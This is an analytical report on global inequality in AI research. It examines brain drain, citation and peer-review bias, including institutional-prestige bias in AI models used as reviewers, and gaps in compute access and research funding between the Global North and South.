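India's net flow in 2025 was minus 16.9 a month, the largest loss among the 21 countries. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) concludes that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country. The data don't establish this, because they leave out China and most of the developing world, and a net figure doesn't show how many people left.

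India's loss is also small, at 203 people over the year, or 0.4 per cent of its roughly 50,000 AI authors and inventors. Brazil lost 43, also 0.4 per cent. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had small net gains of 37 and 31, so some of the movement now benefits other countries in the UN's developing group, though only rich ones.

India used to lose far more people than it does now. Most countries in the data gained or lost no more than 40 people a month, while India's past losses were much larger. Stanford HAI describes the country as moving from net exporter to net absorber of talent, but in 2025 it was still a net exporter.

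Fewer departures probably explain more of this recovery than returns do. India's gains have closely mirrored America's losses, and the United States has long been the main destination for Indian AI researchers. ThePrint suggests that researchers are staying because the United States has become less accessible, not because conditions in India have improved. That is plausible, but Zeki doesn't record why people move or stay. Researchers who stay because they have no better option may publish less than they would have abroad, at least at first.

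### Brain drain and its limits

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* argues that emigration weakens research in the countries people leave, and that the concentration of talent and money in a few companies reinforces itself. The argument is strongest for small research communities. If a university has two people who can supervise doctorates in machine learning and one takes a job in California, it loses half its capacity to train new researchers. A national loss of 0.4 per cent a year can also do more harm than it appears to if the most productive people leave, and such losses add up over time.

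China is the best evidence that the outflow of researchers can reverse, since a growing share of the NeurIPS authors who took their first degrees there now work there too. That share includes both people who returned from abroad and people who never left. China could offer them well-funded laboratories and a large technology industry. Few other developing countries can, so its experience is a poor guide to what will happen in Kenya or Bolivia.

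Emigrants can also help from abroad. If a Nigerian professor in Toronto writes a paper with a former student in Ibadan, Nigeria gets credit under whole counting for a full paper that might not have existed otherwise. Such partnerships may account for some of Africa's many joint articles. In Nigeria, 88 per cent of the articles are international and only 36 per cent have a Nigerian first author, which could reflect these partnerships or foreign teams recruiting a local partner to collect data.

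Researchers could distinguish African emigrants from other foreign co-authors on African papers by looking up where they took their first degrees. If many of them studied in Africa, the continent has lost less through emigration than the number of people leaving suggests. Until someone does this, estimates of how brain drain affects African machine learning will be largely guesswork.

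## Tests for unequal citation and review

Counts of papers and citations can't show whether researchers in poorer countries get less credit for equally good work. Studies that test this have had mixed results. American papers on language processing draw more citations than Chinese or Indian papers from the same venues, and a randomized trial at an ecology journal found that reviewers favored authors in rich countries when they could see the names. Other experiments, including one at a computer science conference, found that an author's country had little or no effect. There is better evidence that the prestige of an author's institution influences both human reviewers and AI models.

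### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of citations needs papers of similar age, venue and topic. A paper from Boston may have 20 citations and one from Bangalore five because the Boston paper is ten years older, appeared at a larger conference or deals with a more popular topic. The language a paper is written in matters too and, in language processing, so does the language it studies.

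Quality is the hardest factor to control for because analysts usually measure it by citations or review scores, which may themselves be biased. Controlling for venue can also hide some of the bias. If reviewers unfairly kept Indian papers out of the best conferences, a comparison within each conference would miss that harm.

Experiments avoid this problem by showing the same paper to different people with different author details, or with none. They work for reviewing but hardly for citation, because researchers can't publish the same paper from two countries and compare how often each version is cited.

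### Citations in language processing

Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, studied about 70,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on natural language processing (NLP). The archive doesn't record where authors work, so the team wrote a program that looked for a country at the top of each paper and, if it found none, matched the institution against a list of about 18,000 universities. In a hand check of 1,000 papers, the program had exactly the right countries for 845. In most of the others, it missed one country or found none. About a fifth of all the papers have no country in the resulting data.

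They then calculated the mean number of citations per paper for each country j up to each year k:

M(j, k) = Σᵢ Cₖ(i) / N(j, k)

N(j, k) is the number of papers the country had published by year k, Cₖ(i) is the number of citations paper i had by then, and the sum covers all of those papers. Rungta and colleagues used whole counting and included only citations from other papers in the Anthology, so a citation in a NeurIPS paper is not counted.

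Among the ten countries with the most papers, the gap between the highest and lowest mean citation counts grew from 6.31 in 2000 to 15.11 in 2021. The United States leads by a wide margin. However, the gap is measured in number of citations, which tends to grow as a field expands and its papers age. If every country's mean had become 2.4 times as large, the gap would have widened just as much without any country falling further behind in relative terms.

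The medians show that a few famous papers account for much of the gap. In 2021 the median Indian paper had three citations and the median American paper had six, which is only three more but still twice as many.

Rungta and colleagues also measured how evenly each of the ten countries spreads its references among the ten. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an equal spread, fell from 0.60 to 0.39. So references became more evenly spread while the gap in mean citations grew. Both can happen at once because a country can win a larger share of references just by publishing more papers, as these invented figures show:

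| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, early | 100 | 900 | 9 | 90% |
| Country B, early | 20 | 100 | 5 | 10% |
| Country A, late | 200 | 4,000 | 20 | 67% |
| Country B, late | 200 | 2,000 | 10 | 33% |

The gap in citations per paper grows from 4 to 10, while the Gini coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.17. China's rapid growth may well have had a similar effect on the real figures.

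The falling Gini coefficient, which Rungta and colleagues treat as an encouraging sign of inclusion, covers only the ten leading countries. These include China and India but no country in Africa or Latin America.

### Controls for venue and topic

Rungta and colleagues tested whether the gap merely reflects where papers appear or what they are about. They compared each country's median with the overall median in 13 venues and ten topics, identifying the topics by common two-word phrases in titles.

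| Country | Venues where it is above the median (of 13) | Topics where it is above the median (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 5 |
| Japan | 1 at most | 3 |
| China | 0 | 3 |
| India | 0 | 1 |

In sentiment analysis (detecting opinions in text), for example, 82 American papers had a median of 7 citations and 65 Chinese papers a median of 4. So neither choice of venue alone nor topic alone explains the gap. But Rungta and colleagues controlled for venue and topic separately, and neither comparison accounts for the age of the papers. Disregarding age puts China's newer papers at a disadvantage.

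A separate comparison does hold the age of papers fixed. The gap between the ten countries is about 3.5 citations per paper one or two years after publication, and about 23 after 15 years. One possible reason is cumulative advantage, an idea that Rungta and colleagues trace to a 1965 study by Derek de Solla Price. Papers with many early citations later receive more, partly because later authors find them in other papers' reference lists.

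Suppose two papers are equally good, but after two years one has four citations and the other has two, because the first came from a famous laboratory. If both totals then grow by 20 per cent a year, the papers will have about 43 and 21 citations 15 years after publication. The gap grows from two citations to about 21, even though both totals grow at the same rate.

The real figures fit this account, but they also fit a gap that grows at a constant rate. At that rate, a gap of 3.5 citations after two years would reach about 26 after 15 years. The two figures also come from different sets of papers, since only papers published by 2006 had been out for 15 years.

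### Citations compared with subject matter

Topic labels are crude, because two papers on sentiment analysis may have little in common. Physics World's *Citations in science are biased towards a handful of nations* reports that a team led by the sociologist Charles Gomez instead compared the text of about 20 million papers from nearly 150 fields, published between 1980 and 2012.

For each field and year, Gomez's team measured two things for every pair of countries: how often one country's papers cited the other's over the next five years, and how similar the words and phrases in their abstracts were. They expressed both as standard deviations above or below the average pair and subtracted one from the other:

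over-citation = citations − similarity of text

For example, suppose German papers cite Brazilian ones half a standard deviation less than average, but the two countries' abstracts are one standard deviation more similar than average. The score is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which means Germany under-cites Brazil. A country's overall score is the average of its scores with all the other countries. Citations from a country's own papers don't count, so Chinese researchers' habit of citing one another doesn't raise China's score.

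The United States was the most over-cited country. China went from under-cited in the 1980s to over-cited in the 2000s. The gap between a "core" of leading scientific countries, including China, and all other countries grew over the period. Brazil, Mexico and Turkey were among the countries that lost ground.

The engineering and computational sciences, the field closest to machine learning here, had the second-largest gap, after the physical and mathematical sciences. The share of all countries that were both outside the core and under-cited rose from 40 per cent in 2000 to 46 per cent in 2012. For most countries in Africa and South America, though, citations roughly matched similarity of text in 2012, so under-citation there was usually mild.

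These results are a weak guide to machine learning today. The data stop in 2012, and the main analysis uses only journals that were already in the data in 1980, which leaves out the conferences. Similar abstracts also don't mean equally good research, so a country can be over-cited on this measure because its papers are better.

Gomez told Physics World that much of the bias arises because scientists in the core countries over-recognize one another. Gates, Gao and Mane (2024), in *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas*, question the division of science into a core and a periphery. They argue that recognition is splitting along regional and cultural lines, and that researchers who focus on Western dominance overlook this.

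### The WSDM experiment

In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors don't know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither knows. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the two at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups of 121 and gave nearly all of the 500 papers two reviewers from each group. All reviewers read papers without names on them, but the review website showed one group the authors' names and affiliations.

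Tomkins and colleagues then estimated how author details changed the odds that a single-blind reviewer would recommend accepting a paper, using the double-blind reviewers' scores as a measure of its quality.

| Feature of the paper | Odds multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Author at a top company | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| Author at a top-50 university | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
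| Same country as the reviewer | 1.15 | 0.71 to 1.86 |
| From the United States | 1.01 | 0.66 to 1.55 |

If a paper has a 25 per cent chance of a positive review, multiplying the odds by 1.58 raises that chance to about 35 per cent, and multiplying them by 2.10 raises it to about 41 per cent.

The experiment tested prestige more directly than country. It compared American papers with all others, so German and Nigerian papers were in the same group. The estimate for American papers also excludes any advantage they got from famous universities and companies. Its interval is wide enough to include a moderate bias for or against American papers.

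The estimates of the prestige effects may be too high. Scores from two double-blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so they are a rough measure of quality. If top companies submit better papers, some of that difference in quality would show up as an effect of affiliation, even if reviewers ignored affiliation. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who could see author names bid for fewer papers and somewhat preferred papers from top institutions, so the two groups of reviewers may have differed in how much they liked a paper's topic.

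### Experiments on an author's country

The most direct test of whether an author's country affects peer review comes from ecology. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022) reports a three-year trial in which the journal *Functional Ecology* randomly chose whether reviewers would see the authors' names. Papers with first authors in highly developed or English-proficient countries fared much better than other papers when reviewers saw the names, but the two groups had similar results when the names were hidden.

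In *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, Fox (2023) found that authors in less developed countries did about as well with their names visible as with them hidden. The bias therefore favoured authors in rich countries, which can still keep others out because journals have limited space. About 60 per cent of the reviewers who weren't told the names said they knew or suspected who the authors were, and 90 per cent of their guesses were at least partly right, so perfect anonymity might have shown a larger effect.

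Hilda Bastian is more cautious in PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*. Bastian could find no published plan for the analysis, and the three researchers who ran the trial were all editors at the journal. Their main analysis counted a rejection with an invitation to resubmit as a success, and one of the results on prestige was statistically significant only with those rejections included. Bastian lists ten randomized trials of hiding authors' names at journals, and most found no effect. The ecology trial, with 1,432 manuscripts, is larger than all the others combined, but it covers one journal in one field.

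A large survey experiment found almost no bias by author's country or university. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, 2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate an abstract. Everyone in a field read the same text, but the author was listed at a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one or a less prestigious one elsewhere. Any overall effect on the ratings was probably no larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

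None of the six fields was computer science, and rating an abstract in a survey has no consequences. Nielsen and colleagues also point out that scientists might ignore papers from little-known places without reading them, or read them and cite something else. Both habits would reduce citations, but the experiment could not detect either.

Older experiments have conflicting results. Nielsen and colleagues describe one in which 899 American public health professors were more likely to recommend an abstract to a colleague when its author worked in a high-income country rather than a low-income one, but only for one of the four abstracts tested. Tomkins and colleagues report that foreign authors did better at the *American Economic Review* when reviewers could see who they were.

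*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) compared ratings by judges in the Global North and South, classified using Wikipedia's list of countries, and also found that region had a detectable but negligible effect. Differences between judges accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in ratings, and differences between papers for 18 per cent.

### Prestige at ICLR

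ICLR has used double-blind review since 2018, according to *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021). Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that the change reduced prestige bias less than its supporters had hoped, and that reviewers of the same paper disagreed more than before.

Preprints may be part of the reason, because a reviewer can often find out on arXiv who wrote an anonymous paper. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examined 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 with borderline scores. At equal scores, ICLR accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. Almost all of the gap was among papers that had appeared on arXiv before the decision.

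This pattern suggests that knowing the authors affects decisions, but the decisions could still be fair, because the senior reviewers who make them may notice strengths that the scores miss. The effect is small. A gap of 1.6 points across every borderline paper would amount to about 167 papers in seven years, and ICLR accepted more than 5,000 in 2026 alone. However, the comparison can't detect bias in the scores themselves, and it concerns institutions, not countries.

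### AI reviewers

AI models now help to write some reviews, so their biases matter too. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 to nine models and changed only the author's name and affiliation. All nine tended to give higher scores to papers with authors at highly ranked institutions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, for example, gave the highly ranked institution the better score in about 15 per cent of comparisons, the lower-ranked one in 6 per cent, and the same score to both in the rest. (These figures are for papers that ICLR had accepted.)

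Prestige seems to influence these models more than country does. In all nine, Tsinghua and Peking universities did better than two low-ranked American universities, Savannah State and Texas A&M–Kingsville. Country may still have an effect. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote of one paper that its affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". The experiment can't fully separate the effects of prestige and country, because the authors' names changed with the country and the African universities were all in the low-ranked group.

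Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, also found that GPT-4o mini gave lower scores to identical papers when they were attributed to less prestigious universities. All four universities in their test are American, so it doesn't test for bias by country. The models in both studies are small or old, and newer ones could behave differently. The direction of any bias can also depend on the model and the task. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked models which of two researchers should get a paper or dataset. Three large models favored the Global South and two small ones favored the North.

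### Bias and other explanations

Unequal citation and acceptance can come from bias, but also from professional networks, language, choice of topic or real differences in quality. Each kind of study can rule out only some of these causes.

| Design | Example | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations within a venue or topic | Rungta and colleagues | Venue or broad topic, one at a time | Bias, networks, language, quality |
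| Citations compared with text | Gomez's team | Differences in subject matter | Bias, networks, quality |
| Papers with similar review scores | Tomkins and colleagues, *Bias at the Borderline* | Large differences in quality | Bias, networks, quality that the scores miss |
| Names shown or hidden at random | *Functional Ecology* trial | Quality, topic, language | Bias, networks |
| Same text, different affiliations | Nielsen and colleagues, Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Quality, topic, language, personal networks | Bias, but not its effect on real decisions |

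The last two designs can rule out topic and language as reasons why results change when reviewers see an author's details, but reviewers can still be biased against a subject without knowing who wrote the paper. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) found that reviews of NLP papers on languages other than English contained biased comments about 40 times as often as reviews of papers on English alone. One reviewer asked why a method covered only Sanskrit. Of the 73 negative comments in the study's labelled set, 62 per cent demanded evidence that a method would work more generally. Some of those demands may be reasonable, but reviewers seldom make them of research on English. This probably hurts researchers in multilingual countries such as India and Nigeria more than those in the United States, even under double-blind review.

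Networks are harder to separate from bias. Researchers often learn about new work from co-authors, former colleagues and conference talks, so they may fail to cite a good paper from Ghana simply because they have never heard of it. Rungta and colleagues found that Africa and South America had very few joint NLP papers with the rest of the world. From 2000 to 2021, the Gini coefficient of collaboration with different regions rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Africa and from 0.41 to 0.61 for South America. They call this a decline in collaboration, but a higher Gini means only that joint papers became more concentrated among a few partner regions, and the number of joint papers could still have risen.

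Bias in review is unlikely to be the main reason why low-income and lower-middle-income countries have only about one per cent of the papers at the leading conferences. If their authors faced a handicap as large as the advantage of top companies at WSDM, the largest effect in that experiment, removing it would at most roughly double their share, to about two per cent. Bias could do more harm indirectly, by discouraging people from submitting papers or from staying in research. Acceptance rates by country would help to show how much of the gap arises before review, and researchers could calculate them for ICLR, which publishes its rejected submissions.

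Differences in paper quality probably explain part of the citation gap, but they don't necessarily reflect differences in ability. A researcher who can afford to test a method on only one small model will usually have weaker evidence for it than one who can test it on ten large models. Reviewers who prefer the more thoroughly tested paper may be judging both papers fairly.

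## Inventories and surveys of computing power and research money

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, limits how many experiments researchers can do and which models they can study. A Nigerian government grant for AI research buys about 1,500 hours on one advanced chip at $2 an hour, while the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train a single model. Inventories show that most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, with China second. They have much less information on how much compute researchers in developing countries can use. The best-known figure, that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has the compute it needs, comes from a blog post.

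### What researchers need compute for

Training is usually the most expensive step. A program feeds a model large amounts of data and gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and researchers measure it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour.

A paper usually requires more than one training run. Suppose a team compares a new training method with three older ones, on models of three sizes, and repeats each run five times because one good result could be luck. That is 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 runs. At 20 GPU-hours each, the team needs 1,200 GPU-hours, and more if a reviewer asks for a fourth model size.

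Large models are also expensive to run after training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies use, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes at least 11 of them. Storing each parameter in one byte cuts that to six, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

Researchers can instead pay a company to run a model for them over the internet. This is cheap for small studies, but they normally see only the model's answers and can't examine or change its parameters.

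### A training run and a research grant

Two AI companies have published how many GPU-hours they used for well-known models. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues give about 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B. In the table, these hours are priced at $2 each, roughly the rate implied by *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (Italian Embassy in Nairobi, 2026), which lists 1.5 million GPU-hours and more than $3 million of compute among the results of an African aid programme.

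| | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, final training run | 30.84 million | $61.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, training | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| The 60 invented runs above | 1,200 | $2,400 |
| One Nigerian research grant | 1,500 | $3,000 |

A report by the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, the programme behind those GPU-hours, describes a Nigerian government scheme that offers local AI researchers and startups grants of around $3,000 each. Paying for DeepSeek-V3 would take nearly 1,900 of these grants, and paying for Llama would take more than 20,000. The models' true costs were higher, because these figures leave out salaries, data and earlier experiments.

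The comparison with DeepSeek is a little unfair, since few American professors could afford to train such a model either. The third row matters more for ordinary research. A Nigerian grant would cover the experiments for one modest paper and leave $600 for everything else. A well-funded laboratory could run the same experiments many times before deciding which results to publish.

Buying chips is even harder. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* puts the price of a GPU at 75 per cent of GDP per person in Kenya and 69 per cent in Senegal. Kenya's GDP per person is a little over $2,000, so the GPU must cost roughly $1,600, about the price of a high-end gaming card. According to GSMA, Nvidia's most powerful chips sell for as much as $40,000, nearly 20 times Kenya's GDP per person.

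### The Compute North and the Compute South

Most researchers who lack their own GPUs rent them from cloud companies. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) mapped where six of the largest companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) kept their GPUs in October 2023. They used the companies' websites to list every cloud region (a group of linked data centres in one area) and recorded whether customers could rent Nvidia's V100 from 2017, A100 from 2020 or H100 from 2023 there. They also looked for two versions made for China but found neither in any region.

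The term Compute North refers to countries with chips suited to training models, and Compute South to those with chips better suited to running finished models. Countries with no AI chips in the public cloud form the Compute Desert, which includes most of the world.

| | Cloud regions | With any of the GPUs | With A100s | With H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
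| Singapore | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| India | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Africa | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 48 | 9 |

Only 30 countries had any of these GPUs. Thirteen of them had nothing newer than the V100, including Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia and South Africa, which was the only African country with a cloud region. Grouping countries by their GPUs doesn't match the usual division between rich and poor countries. If a single region with A100s is enough to place a country in the Compute North, India belongs there and Switzerland, which had only V100s, does not.

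China had no H100s because of American export controls, but those controls don't explain the old chips in Latin America. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips may reach the United States first, where Nvidia is based and early demand was strongest.

The census counts regions, not chips, so a region with 50 A100s counts the same as one with 50,000. Cloud companies treat chip counts as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could provide them. The interviewees generally agreed that American regions had more of each type of chip, so the real gap is probably wider than the table shows. The census also omits Google's own AI chips, smaller cloud companies, and the private clusters on which Meta and others train models.

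The African row may not have changed much in three years. As of July 2026, none of the three big American cloud companies offered self-service H100s or newer Nvidia chips in an African region, according to Spheron's *GPU Cloud Providers in Africa 2026* (2026). Spheron rents out GPUs itself, so it has an interest in pointing this out. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a later Oxford count in which only 32 countries hosted data centres for advanced AI development. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organizations around the world used for AI work.

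A researcher in a Compute Desert can still rent a GPU abroad. Someone in Accra can use one in Ireland, though they will probably pay in dollars and may have to upload large datasets over a slow connection. Lelapa AI, a South African company, describes African startups working when it is night in Silicon Valley to get time on overseas servers. For most academics, then, the lack of a local data centre probably matters less than the lack of money to rent computing power elsewhere.

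Cloud sales show a similar pattern. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) estimates that in 2023 high-income countries bought 84 per cent of American cloud exports, upper-middle-income countries 14 per cent, lower-middle-income countries (including India) only 2 per cent, and low-income countries almost none. These estimates cover all cloud services, including storage and office software, and leave out Chinese providers.

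### Supercomputers

The Top500 lists the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and is updated every June and November. In November 2026 the United States had 163 of the systems and China had 18, the seventh-highest number, although the fastest was a Chinese machine, LineShine. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 quintillion calculations per second. A map by Bakhtiarifard and colleagues shows that African countries were almost entirely missing from the November 2025 list.

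China's count shows how misleading the list can be. A few years earlier, China had 32 per cent of the systems, or about 160, according to an OECD analysis that Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite. Its count has since fallen by about 140 because owners choose whether to submit their machines, and Chinese owners now submit few. China hasn't scrapped that many supercomputers, and it has built the fastest one in the world over the same period.

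The list is also a poor guide to AI. It ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations at high numerical precision, while AI training mostly uses lower precision. More importantly, most of the big AI companies' clusters aren't on it. Only 27 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest in the list's history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres, which are absorbing new hardware.

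### AI chips by country

Counts of AI chips avoid some of these problems. The newest count by country is a database of AI chip imports on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, updated on 12 November 2026. Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips are located. Smuggled chips may not appear in customs records, so Epoch AI estimates them separately, once from allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from evidence of resale in China. The two estimates overlap substantially.

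An earlier approach lists individual clusters from public reports. The Carnegie Endowment reports that, by this measure, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data are a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which have long had strong supercomputers, now play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing.

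Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But most leading AI developers rent their chips, so ownership doesn't show who uses them. Location doesn't show this either, because a cluster in Texas may serve a startup in Bangalore, and one in Johannesburg may serve a bank.

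The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap* reports that the analyst Guy Zibi estimates Africa's share of global AI compute at roughly 0.2 per cent. Stanford HAI gives the world total as the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so Africa's share would be about 34,000. That may be too high, since Cassava Technologies, which has one of the continent's largest AI chip projects, had only 3,000 GPUs running in mid-2026, according to Spheron.

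### Where the 5 per cent figure comes from

None of these inventories shows what an individual researcher can use. For Africa, writers often instead cite the claim that only 5 per cent of the continent's AI talent has adequate compute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), for example, attributes this claim to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP).

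The source is a guest post on UNDP's website. Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, describe an analysis of 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, a network that hosts data science competitions. Lee founded Zindi, and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, a group that promotes African AI. They divided the members as follows:

| Type of access | Share (%) | Approximate number |
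|---|---|---|
| GPUs at their workplace | 1 | 110 |
| Paid GPUs in the cloud | 4 | 440 |
| Laptops without GPUs, or Google Colab | 95 | 10,450 |

This was an analysis of usage data, so nobody asked the members whether they had enough compute. Tsado and Lee don't explain how they chose the 11,000 or how they determined what equipment each person had. Zindi has more than 80,000 registered members in over 180 countries, according to ITWeb. Many people join such sites to learn, and some may not need their own GPU.

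The largest category also includes people in very different situations. Google Colab lets people use GPUs for free for limited periods, long enough to train a small model. The data therefore suggest that about 5 per cent of this group had regular access to GPUs beyond the free service. They don't show that the other 95 per cent had no GPU access, or that the same shares apply to university researchers.

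Tsado and Lee also write that innovators in G7 countries can change their models every 30 minutes during training, while their African peers may wait up to six days. They give no source or measurement for either number and don't specify the model, the dataset or the number of chips, so the contrast is best read as an illustration. The phrase "up to" also suggests that they are comparing an ordinary wait in G7 countries with the longest wait in Africa.

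Their prices are puzzling too. They estimate that $1,000 a month pays for about two hours a day on an A100, which is roughly $16 an hour. Later in the post, $5,000 a month pays for five hours a day, which is about $33 an hour. Perhaps they priced servers with several chips. At $2 an hour per chip, $1,000 a month would buy about 16 hours a day, so the 4 per cent who pay for cloud GPUs could have much more compute than the post suggests.

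The true share of African researchers with good access to compute may well be close to 5 per cent, but this analysis can't establish it.

### A survey of African institutions

A more careful survey, *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (Korir, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), covers institutions instead of individuals. It received 118 responses from 28 African countries in March and April 2026, of which 67 were complete and consistent enough to use. Each institution rated itself on a scale from 0 to 3 for its processors, GPUs, software, data storage, internet connection, energy, governance and funding. Processors and GPUs counted the most towards the overall score.

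The institutions' average score was 1.20 out of 3, or 40.1 per cent of the maximum, which is not the share of institutions ready for AI research. Most institutions were in the lowest two of four tiers, and very few were in the top one. GPUs, ordinary processors, software and connectivity were among the weakest areas. Institutions in North and Southern Africa tended to score higher.

Some countries had very few responses, so Korir and colleagues pulled each country's average towards the continental one, as if five average institutions had also replied. For n responses with a mean of m, the adjusted score is:

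(n × m + 5 × 1.20) / (n + 5)

A country with a single institution scoring 2.4 would therefore get (2.4 + 6) / 6 = 1.4. This stops one good university from making its whole country look well equipped, but it also hides some real differences between countries.

The scores are self-reported, and the invitations went out through mailing lists, professional networks and LinkedIn. Institutions with an interest in computing were probably more likely to reply, so the average for all African institutions may be lower. Most respondents worked on health or climate, so the survey reflects science in general better than it reflects machine learning.

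Its most useful finding may be that chips alone would not solve the problem. Many institutions have no one who has run a GPU cluster. Purchases can take so long that the funding or the price quote expires. Some universities have a fast national research network nearby but poor connections inside their own buildings.

### Did deep learning favor rich institutions?

If compute matters as much as these examples suggest, the institutions that could afford it should have gained an advantage when the field began to need more of it. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed tested this in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They took 2012 as the turning point because deep learning's sudden success that year made GPUs much more valuable for AI research.

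After 2012, large technology companies and universities in the top 50 of the QS world ranking increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while the presence of universities ranked 201–300 and 301–500 declined. Companies published more papers alone, and when they worked with universities they mostly chose elite ones.

To find out whether deep learning caused the change, Ahmed and Wahed used conferences in other parts of computer science to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without it. The estimated effect of deep learning is the difference between that and what actually happened. This is stronger evidence than comparing the years before and after 2012, which would also pick up changes across computer science. They then analysed the papers' text and concluded that access to compute was widening the divide between companies and lower-ranked universities.

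Ahmed and Wahed did not measure how much compute each institution had. Companies also had more data and paid higher salaries, and both advantages became more valuable over the same period. The study compares types of institution, not countries, so it offers only indirect evidence about the Global South. Many universities in poorer countries rank below 500th, outside the groups it compared.

Later work fits the same pattern. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that purely academic teams had become less common in the topics that need the most compute, especially foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues reviewed 6,517 papers on such models and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more compute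 tended to have more citations, but this correlation doesn't show that compute led to the citations, because famous laboratories have both more chips and more readers.

China's recent rise shows that researchers can succeed without the best chips. No Chinese cloud region offered the H100 in 2023, yet two years later Chinese institutions had more first authors at NeurIPS than American ones. But China had many slightly older chips, which most developing countries lack.

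### Research money by region

Poorer regions spend less on research overall. UNESCO's 2021 science report put research and development spending at about 1.8 per cent of GDP worldwide in 2018, but only about 0.7 per cent in Latin America and 0.5 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. The gap in spending per person is much larger, because GDP per person is also lower in those regions.

Private money is more concentrated. American companies attracted $109.1 billion of private AI investment in 2024, nearly 12 times as much as Chinese companies, according to Stanford HAI figures cited by Bakhtiarifard and colleagues. Most of it paid for products and data centres rather than publishable research, but it also bought the chips that company researchers use for their experiments.

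*Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Hung, Adan and colleagues, 2026) counts 46 publicly announced AI infrastructure projects in Africa between 2019 and 2025, worth $12.7 billion in total. Announced projects don't always go ahead. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That is about as much each week as investors announced for all of Africa in seven years.

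Much of the money for African AI research comes from abroad. AI for Development is a £58 million joint programme of the British government and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). It is paying for a university computing cluster, described below, and for an African research hub on AI safety, according to the Global Center on AI Governance.

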